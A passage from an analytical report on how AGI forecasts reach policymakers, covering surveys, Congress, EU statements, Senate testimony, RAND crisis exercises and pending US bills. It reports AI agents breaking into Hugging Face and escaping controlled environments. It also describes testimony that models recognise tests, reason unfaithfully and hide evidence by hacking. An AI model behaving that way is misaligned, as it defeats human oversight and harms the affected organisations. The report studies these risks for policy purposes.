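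Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Their policy views were moderate despite the early dates they gave. Asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. A few rejected the premise of the questions. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment.

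Seventeen respondents gave percentiles in an impossible order, such as a 90% year earlier than their 50% year. The researchers kept these respondents' best guesses and dropped the rest. They were experienced, and nearly all had worked on AI policy, so forecasters who show officials a probability curve should not assume the officials will read it correctly.

The larger weakness is the sample. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people they could reach, and they acknowledge that the survey probably overrepresents those who already think AI is an important issue. Many respondents complained that their colleagues underestimate how fast AI is improving, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." If they are right about their colleagues, a random sample of officials would have given later dates for AGI. In the extreme case, where none of the 239 people who did not respond expects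 AGI by 2032, the share expecting it would fall from 63% of respondents to about 20% of those invited.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported and partnered on the survey, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Any influence is more likely to have affected the choice of questions, which focus on catastrophe and loss of control, than the answers.

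Several respondents said their timelines had shortened in recent months, but no earlier survey of the same group exists to confirm this. The nearest baseline is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which reports surveys of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The questions covered what effects officials expected from AI and how they thought governments should regulate it, and the paper's summary reports no dates for AGI. The samples are much larger, but the views of city and county officials in 2023 cannot show whether people at the Pentagon have changed their minds.

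### What members of Congress had said by early 2026

About 17% of the survey's respondents with government experience, or roughly 16 people, had worked in or for Congress, so the survey is weak evidence of what legislators think. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, the blogger zroe1 (2026) used language models to study every member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements about AI. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China.

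According to *What Washington Says About AGI*, only about 20 of the 535 members of Congress were on record in January 2026 as taking AGI seriously, with no obvious difference between the parties. The post quotes or describes 21 by name, ten Republicans and 11 Democrats (counting Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them). The parties differed more in their concerns. The post describes six of the ten Republicans, but only one of the 11 Democrats, as concerned only or mostly with beating China. The members who worried most about a threat to humanity were mainly Democrats.

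The figure of 20 could be too low, because Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, some of whom may still hold a view. It could also be too high, because the evidence for some names is thin. The remark quoted for Representative Eric Burlison, for example, is that AI will probably be among the century's "most consequential technology transformations", which someone who never expects AGI could also say. The author, who had AI write much of the code, checked some of the scores and found them reasonable but noisy.

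This 4% is based on politicians who chose to speak in public, while the finding that 63% of national security practitioners expect AGI by 2032 is based on confidential answers from people who chose to take part. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Congress is far more sceptical.

Some members of Congress have changed their positions. In 2024 Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that before legislating on the most advanced models he "would need to know what is the threat", as *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports. By September 2026 he was promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful AI systems. Representative Jay Obernolte also told Politico in 2024 that licences for the most advanced models were "the wrong path", and he has since sponsored a bill on catastrophic risk. That bill would make companies publish their safety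 plans but would not require licences, so he may not have changed his mind. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a June 2025 House hearing on China at which members discussed AGI in a way that "would have been unthinkable just months ago".

Surveys of congressional staff have mostly covered regulation. In February 2026, Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported that 57% of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI. In April, 11% of senior staff thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Neither the preference nor the prediction shows whether staff believe the forecasts, since an aide who expects superintelligence in 2028 could have given any answer to either question.

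### What legislators said between September and December 2026

In early September, after leaving Anthropic, Jacob Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to the Axios report *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Sanders said his planned ban on superintelligence would come with a pause in advanced AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Nathaniel Moran, another Republican and one of the members on zroe1's list, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

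The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who come with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" for personal staff to learn the subject in depth when a committee could do it for them. This is one person's view, but an anonymous remark that departs from the speaker's party is better evidence of belief than most speeches, and it suggests that some of the doubt in Congress is private. It also illustrates a difficulty for forecasters, because someone who warns of extinction by 2030 may lose a listener who would have accepted a warning about cyberattacks.

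Republican leaders were openly skeptical. House Speaker Mike Johnson called warnings that AI could wipe out humanity overstated. He said that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Someone who believed the warnings could also make his argument about China. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that other Republicans dismissed the warnings as a money grab by the companies, although they seemed to trust the technology itself.

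Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who is retiring, disagreed with Trump's use of the word "hoax", but wanted the industry to work out its own rules before Congress wrote any of them into law. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, wanted the government to formally test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. But several Republican senators told Roll Call that the group did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at its weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post.

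The alarm among Democrats lasted through the midterm elections. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that reining in the AI companies "can't wait until 2027" and called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In the first week of December, Sanders said the country should treat AI development as a national emergency. Senator Elizabeth Warren also demanded regulation, but her argument did not depend on a forecast of superintelligence. She said the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had shown that he could not be trusted. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas could become law.

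Politicians also had reason to sound worried about AI, whatever they believed. In a September poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Members would have made similar speeches before the November vote whether they shared that view or only knew it was popular.

### Legislators in Britain and Europe

No published survey seems to have asked British MPs or members of the European Parliament when they expect AGI. The closest is Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), in which YouGov questioned 108 MPs in May 2023. The sample was representative of the House of Commons, an advantage over the American survey, but voters elected a new House in July 2024. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 44% of the MPs felt more optimistic than pessimistic about AI and 27% felt the reverse. Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.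 Only 6% thought regulators had the necessary skills, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*.

More recent British evidence is about public positions, and it is hard to tell from these when policymakers expect superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers back a campaign by the pressure group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Some of them may expect it within three years, while others may think that even a small chance of it by 2050 justifies the step. The government's position is also compatible with almost any timeline. In a written answer of December 2025, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, Baroness Lloyd said that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence,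 but that the possibility "must be taken seriously".

Research on the European Parliament has also concentrated on what members say. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) analysed committee hearings for members' views on bias and discrimination. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a later study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, which found that the Parliament's documents described AI in much the same terms from 2020 to 2024, even after ChatGPT came out. In May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, the main political groups warned that Europe depended on foreign companies for the most advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a concern that would make sense even if AI never improved again.

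## How a forecast reaches a government

A forecast can be public for years before any official uses it. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because someone who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. Forecasts of AGI have mostly reached governments through people officials already had reason to listen to, such as company heads, worried employees, expert witnesses and the officials' own staff. These people choose which forecast to pass on, and they usually add a request.

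### A prediction in a budget speech

Ursula von der Leyen argued for a more flexible long-term EU budget in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (20 May 2025), because the current one fixes 90% of spending in advance. She used AI as her example of how fast the world changes. When the EU negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected it "already next year".

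The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the European Commission what Ursula von der Leyen's comments on superintelligence were based on. After a long process, the Commission disclosed statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*). On 10 November 2025, the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists that called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*). A week later, the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025).

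The scientists wanted von der Leyen to retract her sentence, evaluate companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission answered that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only noting that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. It added that planning should prepare for different scenarios. This supports flexible budgets, but it is a weak defence of her sentence, which was plainly a prediction. She could have argued for flexibility without giving a date, as she did in the same passage when she cited floods and heatwaves, whose timing nobody can predict.

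Whether she was right about 2026 depends on what "approach human reasoning" means. If it means solving problems that defeat the best experts, AI did more than approach it that year, when it helped settle mathematical questions that experts had failed to answer for generations. But mathematics is a poor proxy for general reasoning. Mind Matters reports that more than 150 professors signed the Leiden Declaration, which warned that publicity for AI can misleadingly treat particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a model's general reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than chance at picking the better of two research proposals, and OpenAI's agents still failed about one in five research tasks that take a person 15 minutes. If human reasoning includes that kind of judgment and reliability, her prediction was perhaps half right.

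Her other date is harder to defend. Surveys typically give a median around 2050 for machines that beat people at every task, which is much harder than approaching human reasoning. She probably compared two different milestones when she set that date beside the executives' predictions, and so exaggerated how much expectations had changed. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave 2050 as their median for AGI under a demanding definition.

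The scientists were right to object to the procedure. A commission with thousands of staff should have had a better source than three people who sell AI or the chips for it, even if the result was partly correct. But the scientists' letter overreached in claiming, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. METR had published its time horizons eight months earlier, and those are data, though people can reasonably dispute what they imply.

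Von der Leyen relied on executives again in September 2026, this time for a warning. She told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced AI companies, whom she did not name, had said it was time to slow down on self-improving models and "pace the frontier", according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main laboratories to discuss how Europe could support this. The executives' companies are carrying on at the same speed, which makes the call to slow down weaker evidence of what the executives believe.

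### A petition and a resignation

The phrase "pace the frontier" had circulated since 28 July, when employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the statement had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone's capacity to control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

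The statement asks governments to prepare for a slowdown without asking for one now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this was the key to its success, because people could sign without agreeing on how near or how grave the danger is. Some signatories were lukewarm even about the tools for pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. An official would be wrong to read the 1,200 signatures as support for a particular timeline.

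OpenAI welcomed the statement but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a post that The Business Times quotes in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him within an hour and a half. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

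The first members of Congress responded the next day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a daytime talk show, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). He recalled that Elon Musk had given him a similar estimate a year earlier, saying AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity. By Thursday two more safety researchers had resigned, Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google. By Saturday three senators with opposing views on AI had joined the same bill, as The News International reported in *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

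Many lawmakers used the warning to support proposals they already favored. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing his kill-switch bill, and he had been privately promoting a special House committee on AI before Senator Ruben Gallego publicly proposed one. Coxon explained his own preference only on Sunday, on *Meet the Press*. He suggested letting the laboratories regulate themselves while Congress worked on a longer-term framework, and warned that a kill switch would soon be obsolete because a swarm of AI agents might spread by hacking, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*.

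Solender noted that the House was due to sit for only four more days before the midterm elections, which left Congress little time to act. At first, Trump largely dismissed the warnings as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*), and his AI adviser, David Sacks, asked what Coxon had actually revealed. The partisan newsletter amuseonx expands on Sacks's objection in *Follow the Power*. It points out that Coxon produced no memo, data or concealed incident, and that when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet." The newsletter concludes that the press treated a forecast as a disclosure.

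That is a fair description of the post. Coxon gave up shares, which is a reason to think he is sincere, but he said almost nothing new about the models. Sacks also pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had its story ready before Coxon posted, and that staff of advocacy groups shared the post within minutes. This shows that someone planned the publicity well, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is near.

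### A forecaster at a Senate hearing

On 30 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management chaired by Josh Hawley. A forecaster at a hearing has a few minutes to reduce a long scenario to a date, an explanation and a request. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.

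He began his explanation with the roughly one thousand agents that attacked Hugging Face. Automated research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger, he said, and people would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, depending on AI to explain what the company was doing. He also expected misbehaviour to become harder to notice, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

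Kokotajlo then recommended far more transparency, complaining that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had spent just six days on its premises. He also recommended that companies move computing power away from AI research and development, which he said takes up about half of the total at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If that share fell to 10%, as in his example, research and development would have a fifth of its present computing power, and customers, safety work and everything else would have 80% more.

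The transparency proposal doesn't depend much on Kokotajlo's date. A senator who expects automated research in 2045 could still want to know about agents escaping from a laboratory. The second proposal depends on the date more, because slowing research delays whatever benefits it would have brought, and the delay is harder to justify if the danger is decades away. Kokotajlo did not say how far the cut would push back the even odds he gave for 2028. Progress would probably slow by less than four fifths, since companies would drop their least useful experiments first. Without an estimate of the delay, his listeners had a probability but no idea how a decision would change it, which is the problem Sarma and colleagues describe.

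He did suggest a way to tell whether a company was really slowing down: its progress towards automated research would fall below the earlier trend. Outsiders can check this only if they can see the trend, so the test relies on the transparency he asked for. Less than six weeks later, he and his colleagues revised his forecast, moving the likely date to 2027.

### Rehearsing the day after AGI

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises ask people to act as if a forecast had come true. For two hours, 10 to 16 players act as the president's senior national security officials, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. Without needing to prepare, they hear about a crisis, discuss options and recommend a response, then advise again after the crisis develops. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that RAND wants to find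 out which plans and abilities the government lacks because it expects crises to shape American policy on AGI more than advance legislation will.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise. Players first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

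Players who received the same briefing gave nearly opposite advice, partly because they meant different things by AGI and so disagreed about how much time the government had. Someone who expects a very good office assistant can wait for the next budget, but someone who expects a system that starts improving itself on the first day may think a week is too long to wait. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses that would have bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who worried most about safety would have given up some of the American lead for an agreement with Beijing.

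In the Robot Insurgency exercise, which RAND ran four times, players faced a huge cyberattack and disagreed about who was to blame. Their recommended responses were incompatible, depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control. They wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker quickly, which would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2060.

RAND did not assign definitions of AGI at random in these exercises, so a player who already favoured confronting China may have chosen the definition that justified it. People also tend to think an event more likely after imagining it in detail, so two hours of managing a simulated crisis might leave an official more convinced by the forecast than the evidence warrants.

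By October 2025, RAND had run nine exercise scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, which works out to about 700 seats. It has since run "hundreds" of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a similar full-day exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios, partly because they might have little time.

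### A public call for a ban

Campaigners can also reach officials through voters. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hundreds of prominent people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the conservative activist Steve Bannon.

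An earlier statement from the Center for AI Safety said only that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed it. It committed them to very little, while a ban would stop them from building what they say they are trying to build.

Bannon's and Prince Harry's signatures make it easier for politicians of either party to support a ban without looking eccentric. They aren't evidence for the forecast, because neither man has special knowledge of when superintelligence will arrive. Eleven months after the statement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in Congress. There is no evidence that the statement led to their proposal. Sanders defended the idea partly by citing a poll in which Americans overwhelmingly favoured it, and that poll could persuade a legislator who doesn't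 believe any particular timeline.

### Lobbyists, fellows and donors

Most of the people in these accounts were backed by an organisation. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period.

Lobbyists can give policymakers a draft law, which forecasters usually can't. In September 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of congressional offices the text of a possible AI safety bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, as saying that policymakers had wanted to see what its proposals would look like as a bill. The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, but it would also have overridden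 some state laws, and Mowshowitz thought it far too weak. Cimino said it did not cover everything Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Congress had therefore heard Amodei's warning about speed before his lobbyists had a legal text that dealt with it.

Policy fellowships put people who know about AI into government offices. Politico reported in October 2023 that the funder Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The anonymous Democrat who thought it would be "a waste" for personal staff to study AI in depth was describing an office where nobody has time to learn what a time horizon is. A fellow who can explain the term may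 have considerable influence there.

Donors also pay for much of the outside research and advocacy. The newsletter amuseonx, which is hostile to these groups, lists grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, including over $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, about $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and about $500,000 for Encode AI. Encode AI helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, and its general counsel was among the first to share Coxon's post. The fund is associated with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy are also among the donors to the RAND centre that runs the exercises, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

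The newsletter admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that donors who think superintelligence is near give money to people who agree with them. But an official who hears about short timelines from a fellow on the staff, a witness at a hearing and an expert at an exercise may count them as three independent opinions. If the same donors supported all three, the official should count them as fewer. The same caution applies when three companies' lobbyists tell an official that regulation would hand victory to China.

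### Does an earlier date change anyone's mind?

All these efforts assume that people who learn that AGI is near will want different policies. Researchers could easily test this by giving randomly chosen people the same description of AGI, telling some that experts expect it in 2028 and others that they expect it in 2060, and then asking both groups about regulation, spending and a pause. If anyone has published such an experiment, with officials or the public, it is not well known.

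The nearest study varied the policies instead of the predicted date. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States, China and India, asking people to choose between packages of rules whose features varied at random. People strongly supported regulating AI and generally put safety ahead of innovation. They also tended to prefer public oversight to self-regulation and international rules to national ones. The survey took place in December 2025, well before the alarms of the following autumn. If most people already want regulation, a closer date may have little effect on whether they support it, though it could still make them care more about getting it soon.

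A Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), asked the public about timelines. Older respondents tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence sooner, while people who said they knew more about AI tended to expect it slightly later. The survey did not test whether changing someone's timeline would change the policies they support. A correlation between timelines and policy views wouldn't show this either, because distrust of technology companies might lead someone both to expect superintelligence soon and to want strict rules.

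RAND runs the same two-hour scenario many times with different players, so it is well placed to test how officials react to forecasts. It could tell half the groups that China expects AGI within 12 months and the other half that China expects it within ten years, then compare the advice each half gives the president.

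## What the forecasts have changed in United States policy

In October 2016, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Ten years later, Congress is considering bills that would pause the most advanced AI development and imprison people for building superintelligence, but it has passed none of them. The federal measures in force mostly instruct the government itself, and the rules that bind AI companies come from states.

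The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Presidential policy | Federal agencies |
| Pentagon committee on future AI (December 2025) | Enacted | The Pentagon |
| Order on early government access to new models (June 2026) | In effect | Federal agencies; companies may take part |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Signed; first deadlines on 31 December | Nobody, legally |
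| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Large AI developers |
| New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws | Take effect in January 2027 | Large AI developers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal risk evaluation bill | Proposed | Developers of the largest models, if enacted |
| Data centre moratorium bill | Proposed | Data centre builders, if enacted |
| Sanders–Casar superintelligence ban | Proposed | Everyone, if enacted |
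| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill | Proposed | AI developers, if enacted |

### From decades away to a few years

The 2016 committee gave two reasons for its judgment. It accepted the view of most private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the right policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, because the best preparation was to address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems while funding long-term research. The first reason is a forecast, so American policy already rested partly on a long timeline in 2016. The second would also hold on a much shorter timeline, unless AI improved so fast that lessons from existing systems came too late.

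In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Six weeks later Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, probably during Trump's term. He disliked the label AGI but thought it would fit them. The headline, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", was an overstatement, since Buchanan was one former official giving his own expectation. Still, someone who had helped write federal AI policy believed in a short timeline. The policy did not depend on his being right, because a government can want to see safety tests of large models whether or not AGI is near.

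In July 2025, the Trump administration set out its own approach in the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan. Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counts more than 100 directives to federal agencies. Three accompanying executive orders told agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and politically neutral, sped up permits for data centres, and promoted exports of American AI.

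In his introduction to the AI Action Plan, quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, Trump predicts that breakthroughs in AI and similar technologies could "reshape the global balance of power". He predicts a large effect but gives no date, and the prediction doesn't require superintelligence. An official who expected AI to matter about as much as the internet could support nearly everything in the plan. Rivalry with China was its main motive, but it did not adopt the "Manhattan Project-like" programme that a congressional commission had recommended eight months earlier.

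### A Pentagon committee and a bill on risk

Congress has enacted one measure that deals directly with AGI. *Senate Bill 2604* (Bill Sponsor, 2025) lists a July 2025 proposal to require the defence secretary to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The annual defence act, which Trump signed that December, required the Pentagon to establish a similar body with a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026. The committee must study how AI might develop over several periods, including towards AGI, and draft policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

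Forecasts of AGI must have influenced this provision, because nobody would ask the Pentagon to plan for something they thought impossible. But Congress told officials to make their own forecast rather than adopting anyone else's date for AGI, and it placed no duty on companies.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, tried to go further with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, according to Congress Docket, and developers would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about them. Under the text on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy such a system commercially without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Anthropic took in about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so it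 could earn the minimum daily fine in about 12 minutes. A court could impose a larger fine, but a company far ahead of its rivals might still prefer paying to complying.

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would give the Energy Department 90 days to start an evaluation programme and 360 days to recommend permanent oversight to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it (Legisletter, 2025). The bill would also require the department to prepare options, including possible nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise.

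The rest of the bill is about dangers that don't require superintelligence. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and scheming, which usually means that an AI system deceives its overseers to pursue some other goal. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote the list ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Predictions quoted in bills

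Some legislators cite forecasts by the heads of AI companies as a reason to act. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, justifies his *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* partly by noting that Sam Altman and others predict AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years. The bill would fund research on detecting and preventing self-preservation, self-replication and ambition in AI. His office compares the few million dollars he wants with the trillions the country spends defending itself against China and Russia. At that price, even a legislator who gives Altman's prediction a small chance of coming true could vote for the bill.

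In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises the findings at the start of his bill, which quote Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office work. The full text, published by the U.S. Congress, also quotes Bill Gates's prediction that people "won't be needed for most things" within a decade.

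A bill's findings explain its purpose but place no duty on anyone. They also don't show that the forecasts caused the bill. Sanders has criticised large technology companies for years, and the bill is also about electricity prices, which voters notice whatever they think of superintelligence. Republicans responded to the same complaint. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a September vote on a narrow data centre bill but showed no sign of a wider effort to regulate AI. In March, the White House (2026) proposed a framework for legislation to stop electricity costs from surging, protect children, respect intellectual property and prevent censorship. None of those aims depends on a forecast of AGI, and Congress has not enacted the framework.

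### Hacking becomes the main concern

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would restrict its Mythos model to selected customers because the model was so good at hacking. The Associated Press article *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable held soon afterwards. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the invited experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five months later, and his warning intensified a debate that had already begun.

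Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that created a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks he was reacting to the cybersecurity risks of the latest models. If so, the order was a response to a demonstrated ability rather than a forecast. Outsiders can't judge how well the process works. In September, advocacy organisations complained in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the process was confidential, and asked Trump to publish the framework behind it.

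Two days after the order, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of nearly 270 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. It would also establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body that currently has no statutory basis, and give it up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Federal statisticians would have to add questions about AI to their surveys, which would give Congress better evidence about jobs than it has now.

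After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in early September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills and cited agents that had escaped from controlled environments. Legislators can use such incidents more easily than forecasts, because people can object to an AI system hacking a company without accepting a theory of takeoff. Forecasts still affect how people interpret the incidents, since someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 will see an early sign of something much worse, while others may see a security failure that better engineering can fix.

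### The White House Accord

The companies whose leaders signed the White House Accord with Trump on 29 September are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
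2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

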